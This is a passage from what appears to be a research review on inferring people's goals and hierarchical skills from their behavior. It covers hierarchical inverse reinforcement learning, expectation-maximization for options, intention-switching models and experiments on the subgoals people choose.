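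In one test, the hierarchical observer knew the driver's options and watched up to five trips. It stayed confident in the true reward function as the trips accumulated, while an observer with a flat model grew steadily more certain that this function was false.

The flat observer applied Bayes' rule correctly. Each new trip multiplies the odds between two reward functions by the ratio of the probabilities they give to that trip. In the lower row of the table above, if the woman has the option and does not care about the street, that ratio is 64 to 1 in favor of the mistaken conclusion. Two such walks give a combined ratio of 4,096 to 1, and five give more than a billion to 1. More data reduces uncertainty only among the explanations the observer is considering, all of which assume a driver without options. The posterior therefore settles on whichever reward function makes a flat planner behave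 most like this driver. A reward function with free squares along the driver's habitual detours does that better than the true one.

In a second test, the observer also had to infer the options, again from five trips. When the observer assumed the correct β of 0.8, the hierarchical model gave the true reward function a probability of 0.55. The flat model gave it less than 0.03. So the observer needed to know only the kind of skills a driver might have, not the driver's actual skills.

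The result is encouraging, but the conditions were about as favorable as possible, because Cundy and Filan generated the trips from the same model the observer used to interpret them, with skills of the kind the prior allowed. The probability of 0.55 is also only for the reward function. They say the method can find the right options too, but give no comparable figure for that.

### Players of Wikispeedia

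Cundy and Filan's second data set came from people playing Wikispeedia, an online game in which a player starts on one Wikipedia article and tries to reach another by following as few links as possible. The aim to infer is the target article. In their model, the player loses 1 point per click, gains 20 for reaching the target, and has options for reaching the m articles that players visited most often. The top five were United States, Europe, United Kingdom, England and Earth.

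They fitted the model to half of the games. The best fit had about 150 options and a β of 0.4 for top-level choices. They set β at 3 for choices within an option. They find it plausible that a typical player knows one or two hundred topics well enough to navigate to them expertly, and knows the rest badly. Adding the options halved the model's negative log likelihood, so a path with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the flat model would have a probability of roughly 1 in 100 with options.

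On the other half of the games, each model received the first few clicks and had to predict which of two articles was the target. The wrong candidate was a random article at the same distance from the player's current page, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The flat model averaged 62 percent accuracy and the model with options 66 percent, which matched an earlier method that compares the wording of articles. The best earlier method, which used hand-designed features, did better.

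The options therefore made clicks much easier to predict but aims only slightly easier to infer. This makes sense if most players head for a hub first, because a click on United States is then likely whatever the target is, and the observer learns little about the target from it.

The model gives every player these same options, which Cundy and Filan chose by counting visits over all players rather than inferring them for each individual. They fitted only the number of options to include. Another possible, less hierarchical explanation is that players click on famous articles because they recognize the names, without planning a route through them. An option that leads to a popular page would capture some of that too. A flat model with a bonus for popular pages would have been a useful comparison. Cundy and Filan also excluded every game in which the player used the back button, where a change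 of plan would be easiest to see.

Their sampler is far from able to infer 150 options for a single player, as they acknowledge. Most players would also make too few clicks to reveal that many options.

### A separate reward for each piece

Other methods give each segment or option its own reward. To segment the demonstrations, *HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) approximates the motion with a set of linear rules and marks each moment when the best-fitting rule changes. It clusters marks that fall at similar places and times in several demonstrations, and each cluster becomes a subgoal. It then adds a record of the subgoals reached so far to the state and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on the enlarged state.

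The record matters when the learner needs to act differently in the same place at different times. In one of the paper's grids, the learner has to visit one square before a second square gives any reward, and the routes to both go through a narrow passage. Which way to turn in the passage depends on whether the learner has already visited the first square.

This approach assumes a description of the motion in suitable features and near-optimal demonstrations that pass the same subgoals in the same order. It would not fit a woman who goes by way of her office only on some mornings. A change in motion also does not have to coincide with a subgoal. She might walk past the office door without slowing down, and a bend in the road could produce a mark where she has no subgoal. Šošić and colleagues object that the inference runs in isolated stages, each passing on only a single best estimate. If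 the first stage puts a cut in the wrong place, the rewards learned later cannot correct it. They could correct it in Cundy and Filan's posterior, because there the options and the rewards have to explain the path together.

Krishnan and colleagues instead aimed to produce rewards that help a robot learn quickly. On a simulated parking task with five demonstrations, a learner using their rewards succeeded 93 percent of the time after 1,250 practice runs, compared with 60 percent for the baseline. In a maze with only one route, however, adding segments slowed learning by 60 percent. These results don't show whether the segments match anything in a demonstrator's planning.

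*Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang, Lee and Hwang, 2019) starts with information that the other methods try to infer: the options, the rule for choosing among them, and a record of which option was running at every step. It uses this information to derive one reward function per option. The method looks for values under which no small change in how an option acts or when it stops would raise the expected reward. It then converts those values into candidate rewards and selects among them with a further test for a maximum. In one experiment, a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. The researchers supplied two options by hand, gathering speed in the valley and then driving to the top, and the demonstrations came from simulated experts.

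A reward for a single option also explains less than the reward in Cundy and Filan's model. The reward for "go to the office" describes what counts as getting there well, but not why the woman wanted to go that way. In their model, one reward function covers the whole trip, and she picks an option because of what it is worth to her under that function.

In *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2022) learn options and a reward function jointly, without the labels that Hwang and colleagues require. Their algorithm alternates between estimating which option was active at each step of the demonstrations and using that estimate to improve the options and the reward. The reward comes from a network trained to distinguish the demonstrations from the algorithm's own imitations. They evaluate the result by how well it controls simulated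 robots, but options can work well for control even if the demonstrator used different ones.

### Later work with human data

Little work infers options and rewards together from human behavior. Cundy and Filan recovered a simulated driver's options and rewards from an unlabeled record of what it did, but no study appears to have done this for a real person.

Several studies infer people's aims but fix the hierarchy of skills beforehand. Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018), in *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used recordings of real drivers merging from a ramp. Their upper level is the decision to yield or to pass, and their lower level is the exact path and speed. They sorted the recordings by decision and learned a separate set of preferences for each, covering such things as speed, smoothness and courtesy to the other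 car (a driver who merges behind may care more about comfort). But they chose the division into yielding and passing themselves. *SPLASH!* (2025) describes a method that learns rewards from people's demonstrations of a long adversarial game. The demonstrators chose directly among ready-made options, so the method did not have to infer the options.

A second line of work looks for changes in what someone wants during an episode. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) assumes a fixed number of intentions, each with its own reward function, and random switches between them. A forward-backward calculation, related to the recursion above, estimates which intention was active at each step. The researcher sets the number of intentions, which Zhu and colleagues regard as an advantage because it lets the researcher decide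 how fine the distinctions should be. The number is therefore not a finding about the animal. Their real data came from mice, as did those of *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025), which first learns recurring patterns of behavior and then derives rewards from them.

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a small recurrent network to make switches between intentions depend on what has happened so far. For example, a traveler can become more likely to give up with each barrier. For mice in a maze, the method found three intentions, which the researchers identify as seeking water, going home and exploring. It also predicted the mice's moves better than an earlier method did. Part of that advantage may be artificial, because the network receives the current action as input before it assigns the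 intention meant to explain it.

Sheng and colleagues also applied the method to recordings of people steering a robot arm. Without any labels, it divided the work into approaching, grasping, carrying and idling. This is probably the closest anyone has come to inferring segments and rewards together from human behavior. But almost any job of moving an object has these phases, so finding them reveals little about how a particular operator organizes the work. In these models, a person also switches from one intention to the next because of chance or history, not because the next one serves an overall goal.

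The gap exists partly for technical reasons. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) counts multi-intention models among the field's most notable recent advances, but describes fitting them as a nested problem, in which every guess about the hidden intentions requires solving for the rewards again. Researchers with human data may therefore prefer to add a simpler limitation to the planner.

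Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, modeled 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Their model infers one reward function together with how far ahead people look, which can change from moment to moment. The model's most probable action matched the person's action 65 percent of the time in the crossing task and 72 percent on the highway, compared with 55 and 63 percent for the standard method, which assumes unlimited foresight. The two methods still inferred similar rewards, with correlations of about 0.75 and 0.86.

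An imitation method that uses options predicted the next action least accurately in both tasks, at 36 and 17 percent. This is only weak evidence that people don't use options, because the method learns no reward and does not treat options as skills that a person chooses for their value. Simple imitation, which uses neither rewards nor options, predicted best in the crossing task and tied for best on the highway, so accuracy at predicting the next action is a poor guide to whether a model has correctly inferred a person's skills and aims.

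## How can action groupings be found without assuming a goal?

An observer can also look for options without working out what the person wants. This approach treats the option as a hidden state that can last for several steps and affects every action. The basic model has no reward function, so the observer avoids the heavy computation needed to solve for the values Q. But the model gives only the probability that a person picks an option in a given state, not her reason for picking it.

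### The option as a hidden state

Zhang and Paschalidis (2020), in *Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM*, give a rule for how the hidden option changes from step to step. If option o is running when the person arrives in state s, the probability that she follows option o′ for her next action is

P(o′ | o, s) = ζ(s, o) × P(o′ | s) + (1 − ζ(s, o)) × [o′ = o]

where ζ(s, o) is the stopping rule of option o, P(o′ | s) is the probability that she picks o′ after stopping, and the bracket equals 1 if the option stays the same and 0 otherwise. If she stops an option and picks the same one again, the observer sees no difference, which is one reason why stopping and selection can be confounded, as a later section proves.

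Cundy and Filan derived P(o′ | s) from the value of each option. Here the observer estimates it from the record, along with the stopping probabilities and the policies. For a person with three options on a grid of 25 squares and four directions of movement, there are 350 numbers to estimate, unless the observer assumes that some of them are related.

### Expectation-maximization

If the observer knew which option was running at every step, estimating the numbers would only take counting. If the observer knew the numbers, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each option at each step. Expectation-maximization, or EM, starts from a guess at the numbers and alternates between these two calculations:

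1. In the forward pass, go through the record from start to end. At each step, calculate how probable each option is, given everything up to and including that step's action.
2. In the backward pass, go from end to start. At each step, calculate how probable the rest of the record would be if each option were running now.
3. Multiply the two results and rescale them to sum to one. These smoothed probabilities use the whole record. Calculate in the same way how probable it is that each option stopped at each step.
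4. Update the numbers by counting, with each step contributing to every option in proportion to its smoothed probability. Return to step 1.

For complicated policies, step 4 searches for the numbers that best fit these weighted counts. Zhang and Paschalidis corrected an earlier version of the algorithm, which ignored evidence from later states about the current option.

Suppose a left turn at every corner suits the option "go to the office" and a right turn suits "go to the station". The observer thinks the two options are equally likely at the start. The observer currently guesses that the woman makes the turn that suits her option with probability 0.8 and keeps the same option from one corner to the next with probability 0.9. She turns left, then right, then left.

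| Turn | Probability of "go to the office" after the forward pass | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 80% | 75% |
| Right | 42% | 67% |
| Left | 75% | 75% |

After the second turn, the forward pass favors the station. The third turn makes it more likely that she was heading for the office throughout and made a slip. The observer updates the first guess of 0.8 by averaging the probabilities that each turn suited the running option, which gives (0.75 + 0.33 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.61. The probability of keeping an option falls only from 0.90 to 0.88. The next round starts from these new numbers.

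### What the guarantee assumes

EM can settle on numbers that no small change would improve but that are far from the truth. Zhang and Paschalidis proved the first guarantee for an algorithm that learns options from states and primitive actions alone. If the first guess is close enough to the truth and the record is long enough, then with high probability

distance from the truth after n rounds ≤ κⁿ × (starting distance) + Δ / (1 − κ)

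Here κ is the factor by which one round would shrink the distance if the observer had unlimited data, and Δ is the most that a limited record can shift the result of one round. If κ is 0.9, forty rounds remove more than 98 percent of the starting distance, and the remaining error is at most about ten times Δ, which shrinks as the record gets longer.

The proof needs early events to lose their influence on later ones. To ensure this, Zhang and Paschalidis add a "failure" to the model. Whenever an option would continue, there is a small fixed chance that the person draws one at random instead. The other conditions are harder to meet when the observer is watching a real person:

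| The guarantee assumes that | For an observer of one person |
|---|---|
| her behavior has exactly this form, and the observer knows the failure probability | her next option may depend on her final destination, which the recorded state may leave out |
| the observer knows how many options she has | this is usually one of the things to find out |
| every choice has some probability | this excludes an option that always stops at the office door and never before it, but allows one that nearly always does |
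| the record starts after her behavior has settled into a long-run pattern | a single trip has a beginning and an end |
| the first guess is close to the truth | the observer has no way to check |
| κ is below 1 | Zhang and Paschalidis could not verify this even for their own example |
| the numbers are identifiable, in that each update has a single best answer with unlimited data | the proof takes this for granted, so it is no evidence that only one hierarchy fits her behavior |

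Researchers often choose the number of options by testing predictions on held-out data, but the guarantee does not cover that procedure. The guarantee also does not specify how long a record an observer needs, because that depends on the form of the policies.

### Thousands of steps for three numbers

Zhang and Paschalidis's numerical example gives a rough idea of the sequence length involved. A simulated agent moves along a row of four places and has two options, one for each end. Only three numbers are unknown: how often it picks the option for the nearer end (0.6), how often its action suits the option (0.7), and how often it stops on reaching the end it was heading for (0.8). The algorithm started with each estimate 0.1 below the true value and ran on 50 sequences, using the first 5,000, 8,000 or 10,000 steps of each.

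The average error fell quickly at first, and longer sequences gave better results. After about 300 rounds, the error rose slightly and then leveled off, because some runs had settled on wrong answers. With 8,000 steps, only about 60 percent of runs cut the starting error by half or more. In another test with the same number of steps, the first guesses were up to 0.3 too low, and the algorithm did not get close to the true values.

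This problem was also easy because the algorithm was given where each option led and had to estimate only how closely the agent followed it. Counting each block as one step, a woman who walks twelve blocks each morning would need more than a year to supply 5,000 steps. Seo and Unhelkar (2022), in *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, recorded 33 people playing two short online games, and each person supplied only about 260 steps. Zhang and Paschalidis note that several independent records make the problem easier than a single one. But pooling records from different people assumes that those people share the same options.

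Laboratory animals can supply far more data. The ten mice whose maze runs Sheng and colleagues analyzed supplied about 12,000 steps each, on average.

Computation also becomes a problem with so many steps, because every round of EM goes through the whole record. In *Online Baum-Welch algorithm for Hierarchical Imitation Learning*, Giammarino and Paschalidis (2021) present an algorithm that processes each state and action once and then discards it. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of which option is active now. For each option that might be active, it also keeps a separate running average of how often each combination of old option, stopping, new option, state and action has occurred. The averages are separate because a new action can change which option seems to be active, which changes how earlier steps are interpreted. On standard test problems, the online version worked well and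 sometimes beat the version that rereads the whole record. It saves time and memory, but it does not make a short record more informative. It also leaves out the failure mechanism, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

### Segmentation by clustering

Another approach infers the number of skills from the observed paths. *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation* (Cockcroft, Mawjee and colleagues, 2020) builds on a method that uses a beta process, a prior that sets no limit on the number of skills but encourages different paths to share them. A sampler proposes ways to divide the paths into segments, sometimes adding or removing a skill. For each skill, the method pools the segments and uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward that explains them. It then scores the division by how well the resulting policies predict the actions. The observer therefore does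 not need to assume a goal for the whole path, though the method still infers a separate reward for each skill.

To turn the segments into options, Cockcroft and colleagues draw one boundary around the places where a skill's segments usually begin and another around the places where they end. They tried this on 5,000 paths through the four-room grid and found four skills, all ending at or near the doorways. The options resembled those that Sutton and colleagues had designed by hand, and they sped up learning about as much.

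The abstract mentions human demonstrations, but the paths came from Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm that here chose only among primitive actions. The method therefore found four skills even though the demonstrator had none. The doorways are bottlenecks, like the bridge in the earlier example, so the segments probably reflect the layout of the rooms rather than a way of planning. This isn't a problem for the paper, because its purpose was to help a learner.

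### Switching intentions

The switching-intention models described earlier have a similar structure, with an intention as the hidden state. They differ mainly in how they explain a switch. In Zhu and colleagues' model, the next intention depends only on the current one, so the model cannot account for how many setbacks a traveler has had. SWIRL, another recent method, handles history by treating each combination of recent places as a separate state. Sheng and colleagues point out that this quickly becomes unmanageable, because remembering just two places in a maze with 127 locations gives 16,129 combinations.

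Sheng and colleagues' recurrent network avoids this by summarizing the history itself. They tested it on a simulated agent that became more likely to abandon its goal with every barrier it met, and the inferred switches followed the agent's hidden count of barriers. However, their model treats the intentions at different steps as independent given the record, so an intention has no stopping rule and isn't modeled as a unit that someone starts and finishes. For the mice, the researchers penalized frequent switching, so segment length is partly their choice.

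### Checks against what people reported

To check whether a recovered hidden state matches the person's actual one, an observer needs other evidence of what the person intended. In their 2022 experiment, Seo and Unhelkar collected this evidence by having participants select their next destination, which was the hidden state, on the screen as they played two games. In one game, the participant and a simulated partner carried heavy boxes to a flag together, and in the other they collected trash bags separately.

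The researchers trained a Bayesian relative of EM on two-thirds of the games, giving it all or some of the selected destinations. They then used the trained model to infer the destinations in the remaining games from the players' moves:

| Share of training destinations given | Steps with the correct destination, boxes | Steps with the correct destination, trash bags |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86% | 70% |
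| 50% | 84% | 65% |
| 20% | 80% | 58% |
| Random policy, for comparison | 28% | 23% |

These results show that a model can learn to infer people's stated destinations from a modest number of games. But even with the fewest labels, the model learned from some of the participants' own answers, and the researchers had supplied the list of possible destinations. Participants could also pick up only the item they had selected. Someone who has to name a destination before she can act will probably plan by destinations, even if she otherwise wouldn't.

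*Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) asked 40 people for their intended destination during similar games and let them correct their answers while watching a replay. The researchers trained a model on 30 percent of these answers, then gave it each destination in turn and let it play. It completed the intended subtask within 20 steps 79 percent of the time in the box game and 58 percent in a flood-rescue game. The model therefore usually acts in line with an intention it is given, which is easier than inferring the intention from the action. Seo and colleagues note that a player carrying a box is almost always heading for the truck, while a player with empty hands could be heading for any of the boxes.

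They also built an automated coach that used the model to spot when teammates had conflicting plans. In a randomized trial with 60 participants, average scores rose from 78.6 to 90.8 in the box game and from 5.3 to 6.1 in the rescue game. The other group had no coach, so the trial does not show how much of the gain came from inferring intentions correctly and how much came from getting good advice of any kind.

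Seo and Unhelkar (2025), in *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations*, extended the approach to larger tasks, this time with simulated teams. With labels for 20 percent of the demonstrations, the new algorithm identified the correct subtask 57 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 to 50 percent for guessing. They warn that without labels, several solutions can fit the same demonstrations. An algorithm trained without labels also has no way to connect its hidden states with actual subtasks.

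Researchers cannot ask animals to label their behavior. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* tests its method on simulated tasks with known rewards before applying it to mice. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares rewards inferred from the behavior of mice with measurements of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, and reports a correlation of about 0.3. This provides some independent support for the inferred rewards but does not test the groupings, because the analysis started from predefined units such as grooming and sniffing.

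### Why good prediction is not enough

Without reports or measurements, researchers usually judge a model by how well it predicts or reproduces behavior. But models with different groupings can make the same predictions. Suppose a person turns left or right at every corner with equal probability. She may have one option that turns at random, or she may choose at random between a left option and a right option that each end after one corner. Any sequence of turns is equally likely under both hypotheses, so observing her turns would never favor either.

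In Seo and Unhelkar's 2025 results, a hierarchical learner's advantage over a flat one did not reliably show whether teams followed subtasks. The teams followed subtasks in four of the simulated tasks, but a flat learner that imitated them scored about as well as the hierarchical learner in three. In two battle simulations, the teams had no subtasks, yet the hierarchical learner earned more reward, 9.9 against 8.4 in one and 8.2 against 7.8 in the other. The second difference is small compared with the variation between trials, and the two learners won equally often. An observer who inferred a hierarchy from the better score would still have been wrong about both battle teams.

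A hidden state can improve a model's predictions simply by giving it more ways to fit the record. When Sheng and colleagues increased the number of intentions from one to six for the human-operated robot arm, the typical probability their model assigned to the next action rose from 8 to 44 percent on held-out recordings, with no sign of leveling off. With five or more intentions, however, the segments became very short, and the added intentions captured brief adjustments of the gripper. The researchers therefore presented the version with four intentions, because they could name those intentions.

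Part of this improvement probably comes from the flaw described earlier. With more intentions available, the network can match the intention more closely to the action it has just been given. Holding back some recordings does not prevent this, because the network is given the actions in those recordings too.

Their simulation of the agent that gives up also shows that the model that best predicts actions may not best recover the values behind them. The switching model predicted the agent's actions best, but a simpler model with only one reward function estimated the values for the agent's main goal more accurately, with an error of 2.06 compared with 2.40. The switching model was more accurate only for the values that guided the agent after it gave up.

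## Which subgoals do people choose, and how has this been measured?

When two hierarchies predict a person's behavior equally well, their relative probability under Bayes' rule depends only on the prior. An observer therefore needs to know something about which subgoals people tend to choose. Cundy and Filan assumed that a taxi driver learns routes to landmarks, which is sensible for taxi drivers but does not apply to other tasks. Several theories of planning are more general. Each scores every possible hierarchy for a given map, and an observer could expect people to have the high-scoring ones.

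### Three ways to score a hierarchy

Solway and colleagues propose that the best hierarchy gives the shortest description of the solutions to all the trips a person might have to make. Specifying one choice among k alternatives takes log₂ k bits, so the length of a description is

length = Σ log₂ kᵢ

summed over all the choices that the description has to specify. An option's own steps count only once, however many trips use the option. Suppose ten trips begin with the same four steps, each at a corner with three streets. Without options, these steps take 4 × log₂ 3 = 6.3 bits per trip, or 63 bits in total. With an option that covers them, each trip starts with a choice among three streets and the option, which takes 2 bits. Ten such choices plus one copy of the steps come to about 26 bits. For a single trip the option would not be worth having, because it would raise the total from 6.3 to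 8.3 bits. Solway and colleagues also prove that the hierarchy with the shortest description minimizes the average number of attempts (a geometric mean) that someone needs to find a solution by trial and error.

Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, start from what a person believes about the world. In their model, people assume that places belong to hidden groups, and they infer the groups from the map G:

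P(H | G) ∝ P(H) × P(G | H)

Two places in the same group are connected with probability p, and two places in different groups with the lower probability pq. Each pair of linked groups also has one connection that always exists, called a bridge. P(H) is the same restaurant prior Nakahashi and colleagues used for item lists. Someone who plans with such groups ignores every connection between them except the bridges, so she can miss a shortcut. Tomov and colleagues compare this to people who go through a central location because they don't know the direct way, much like the woman who walks past her office.

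In their model, the groups also depend on experience. Places that often occur in the same trip, or offer similar rewards, are more likely to be grouped together. They report that the trips people had to make changed the groups they formed, even on maps that favored no particular grouping. An observer who has only a map may therefore miss part of what determines the hierarchy.

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, score a set of subgoals by how much planning it saves. For a trip to goal g, the value of being at place s is

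V(s) = max over z of [V(z) − steps(s, z) − search(s, z)], with V(g) = 0

where z can be any subgoal in the set or the goal itself, and search(s, z) is the expected time to find a route from s to z. The score of the set is the average value over all trips. Their example is someone who has to get from work to the post office and first heads for a familiar café on the way, because the rest of the route is easier to plan from there.

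The score depends on how a person searches. Correa and colleagues tried several search methods, including random wandering, which a subgoal never shortens. The method that fit people best checks everything one step away, then starts over and checks everything within two steps, then three, until it finds the goal.

### A town where the theories disagree

In an example town with six places, A, B and M are all connected to one another, and so are M, C and D. E connects only to D. M is the bottleneck between A and B on one side and C, D and E on the other.

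M is the subgoal that reduces planning the most, measured by the number of places the search checks, including repeats. A trip from A to E takes 18 checks on average without a subgoal, 14 with M as the subgoal and 11 with D. D is better for that trip, but M helps on 12 of the 30 possible trips and D on only 8. Averaged over all 30, M saves 1.1 checks per trip and D saves 0.8.

With Tomov and colleagues' settings, the grouping model's most probable answer for such a small town is no division. Among divisions into two groups joined by a bridge, the most probable separates E from the rest. It is about 1.8 times as probable as the division into {A, B, M} and {C, D, E}. Only one street crosses the boundary in the first division, while two cross it in the second. The ends of the bridge, D and E, become the subgoals, although no one passes through E on the way to anywhere else.

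For the shortest-description theory, Correa and colleagues allow only divisions in which every region has at least one place that does not border another region. The two that qualify are {A, B, M} with {C, D, E}, and {A, B, M, C} with {D, E}. In both, the places on the boundary are M, C and D, and the theory weights all three equally.

| Place | Shortest description | Inferred groups | Looks saved per trip as a subgoal |
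|---|---|---|---|
| M | subgoal | – | 1.1 |
| D | subgoal | subgoal | 0.8 |
| C | subgoal | – | almost 0 |
| E | – | subgoal | 0 |
| A or B | – | – | 0 |

C looks like an odd subgoal, since no shortest route between two other places passes through it. This is partly a result of converting regions into subgoals. Solway's and Tomov's theories are about regions, and Correa and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to do the conversion.

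### Experiments with a clear bottleneck

Solway and colleagues ran four experiments, all with students or other members of the Princeton community. In the first, 40 people learned the layout of a town with ten locations without seeing a map. For 40 to 55 minutes, they only practiced naming each location's three neighbors. They then chose where to put a bus stop that they could jump to from anywhere during later deliveries. After an adjustment for chance, people chose the two locations at the bottleneck 4.4 times as often as the others. This shows that people can find a bottleneck from local information. But a bus stop is not quite a subgoal, and Solway and colleagues acknowledge that the question may have led people to think in a way they otherwise would not have.

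The next two experiments left out the bus stop and used a town of 19 locations with one bottleneck. In the second, ten people were sometimes asked to mark all the locations on a shortest route, in any order, and sometimes to mark just one. In both cases they tended to pick the bottleneck first. In the third experiment, 21 people answered questions of the form "If you had to go from A to B, would you go through C?" They were right 98 percent of the time, and they answered faster when C was the bottleneck than when it was a location next to it. This held for both "yes" and "no" answers, and how often each location came up did not explain the difference.

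The response times fit the idea that people first work out which side of town they need to be on. They could also mean that the bottleneck is easier to remember, as a landmark would be. These participants saw the map at regular intervals, and the bottleneck stands out on it.

The fourth experiment is closer to ordinary behavior because nobody had to name a location. Thirty-five people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which they move pieces between three posts under rules about which piece may sit on which. Some problems had two equally short solutions, one that crossed a single boundary between regions of the puzzle and one that crossed two. Seventeen people took the single-boundary solution more often, seven took the other more often, and the remaining eleven apparently showed no preference. On average, people favored the single-boundary solution, but this tendency would be a poor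 guide to what any one person will do.

These experiments cannot settle which theory is right, because the theories nearly always make the same predictions on maps with an obvious bottleneck. Tomov and colleagues simulated the first two experiments with their own model and reproduced the preference for the bottleneck.

### Thirty maps chosen at random

Correa and colleagues therefore looked for maps that had not been designed to have a bottleneck. There are 11,117 ways to connect eight places so that each can be reached from every other. The experiment required at least ten trips that take three or more steps, which left 1,676 maps, and they drew 30 of these at random. They recruited participants online and gave each person one map. Of the 952 people who finished, they kept the 806 who had learned to navigate reasonably well, which left 21 to 30 per map.

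Each person first made 60 trips. Half were short filler trips between neighboring places, which the researchers chose so that the most useful places would not also be the most visited. The screen showed the places in a circle in random order, so distances on the screen were unrelated to distances on the map. People saw only the connections from their current place, except for regular, brief views of the whole map.

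Then came three kinds of question:

- The indirect question asked people to plan a trip and choose a location they would visit along the way.
- The direct question asked which location they would set as a subgoal for the same trip, and let them answer that they would set none.
- The teleportation question asked once, without reference to any trip, which location they would pick for instant teleportation.

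Averaged over people, answers to the direct and indirect questions had a correlation of 0.98. The teleportation answers had a correlation of only 0.58 with either. This is some reason for caution about the bus-stop experiment, which asked a question much like the teleportation one. However, each person answered the teleportation question once and the others ten times, so the teleportation results are noisier.

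The table shows how much better each theory or rule of thumb predicted the answers than random choice did. The numbers are likelihood-ratio statistics, and higher is better.

| Predictor | Direct | Indirect | Teleportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Planning cost, step-by-step deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
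| Shortest description | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Inferred groups | 3,679 | 3,056 | 102 |
| How often the person had visited the place | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |
| Number of connections | 2,534 | 1,923 | 116 |
| Planning cost, random wandering | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

Among the theories, planning cost with step-by-step deepening best predicted people's answers to all three questions. The best predictor overall was a rule of thumb called betweenness, which is how often a place lies on the shortest routes between other places. In the six-place town, M lies on the shortest route for six pairs of places and D for four. Betweenness and planning cost usually favor the same places, and Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like betweenness to keep planning costs low. But computing betweenness exactly requires finding all the shortest routes, which people are unlikely to do. Visit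 counts are easier to work out, but they predicted the answers less well.

The ranking of the theories is less certain than the general finding that people favor places on many short routes. The shortest-description and inferred-groups theories may have ranked lower because their regions had to be translated into subgoals. All the theories assume that every trip is equally likely and that the person knows the map perfectly, but these participants did not know it perfectly. About a quarter of them said they had drawn or photographed the map, although excluding them made little difference to the results.

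The size of the effect matters more to an observer than the ranking. On the indirect question, a place that scored one standard deviation higher on planning cost was about five times as likely to be someone's answer. An observer could use such a figure to build a prior, with P(H) proportional to exp(λ × score), where λ measures how strongly people favor good hierarchies. In the six-place town, a λ of 2 would make M only 1.8 times as probable as D. Clear evidence from the person's own trips would quickly outweigh this prior, so it would matter most when the trips fit both subgoals.

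### Do people use the subgoals they report?

The prior is only useful if the subgoals people report resemble the ones they plan with. Correa and colleagues checked this by comparing the subgoal a person reported for a trip with the route they had taken on it earlier. They included only trips where the person had taken one of several equally short routes. On the direct question, the subgoal lay on the person's route 75.4 percent of the time, compared with the 70.5 percent expected if people had picked at random among the shortest routes. On the indirect question, the figures were 70.6 and 65.2 percent.

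These differences are statistically reliable but small. Chance agreement is already high because the shortest routes between two places on such a small map often share most of their stops. Even so, agreement in the reports was only about a sixth of the way from chance to perfect.

Correa and colleagues give several reasons why the true link may be stronger. They asked about subgoals minutes after the trips, because asking during a trip might lead someone to go to the subgoal. People were still learning the map while they traveled, so they may have had different subgoals by the time they answered. They could also see the connections from their current place while traveling, but had to answer the questions from memory. These reasons are plausible, but they don't show how strong the link would otherwise be.

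Other results also suggest that the reports are informative. People who named a subgoal more often, instead of answering that they would set none, had taken shorter routes (correlation −0.29). Betweenness was also the best predictor of which of several equally short routes people took, and that test didn't use the reports. However, the instructions during the trips included a suggestion that setting subgoals might help, so the experiment is better evidence about which subgoals people choose than about whether they would plan with subgoals unprompted.

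A preference for routes through well-connected places can arise without subgoals. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, trained small neural networks to predict shortest routes on the same 30 maps and on 50 larger ones. When several routes were equally short, the training examples included each equally often. The networks still came to prefer routes through places with high betweenness, on trips they had never seen and, in one version, on new maps. Networks trained on random walks did not develop this preference.

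Nobody had given these networks subgoals or a way to compute betweenness. They had been trained on many short routes that passed through the same places, and they favored those places on new routes too. One type of network could fill in the stops of a route in any order, so Li and McClelland could check which stop it filled in first. These first stops did not match the subgoals that people report. The networks thus reproduced people's preferences among routes without reproducing their subgoals, and an observer who saw only the routes could not tell the networks from people. Botvinick and Plaut's coffee-making network raised the same difficulty for actions.

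### Programs that people write

Some experiments have people write down their groupings, so there is no need to infer them. In Lightbot, a computer game, players program a robot to switch on all the lights in a small world of blocks. The robot has five primitive actions: walk, jump, turn left, turn right and switch on a light. Players can store a sequence of actions as a routine and call it as often as they like, so the finished program shows which actions they grouped together.

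Sanborn, Bourgin and colleagues (2018), in *Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction*, had people program a robot to solve puzzles in which the shortest path and the shortest program conflict. The shortest path through one puzzle takes 46 actions, and the best program for it has 29 instructions. A 22-instruction program also solves the puzzle, but takes the robot 87 actions. None of the 164 participants had programming experience. Those who could store routines wrote shorter programs than those who could not, and their robots took longer paths. In two of the puzzles, a group that had no routines and no instructions about length produced more repetitive paths than a group that was paid to keep its paths short. Repetition gained them nothing in the game, but Sanborn and colleagues suggest that it made the solution easier to keep in mind.

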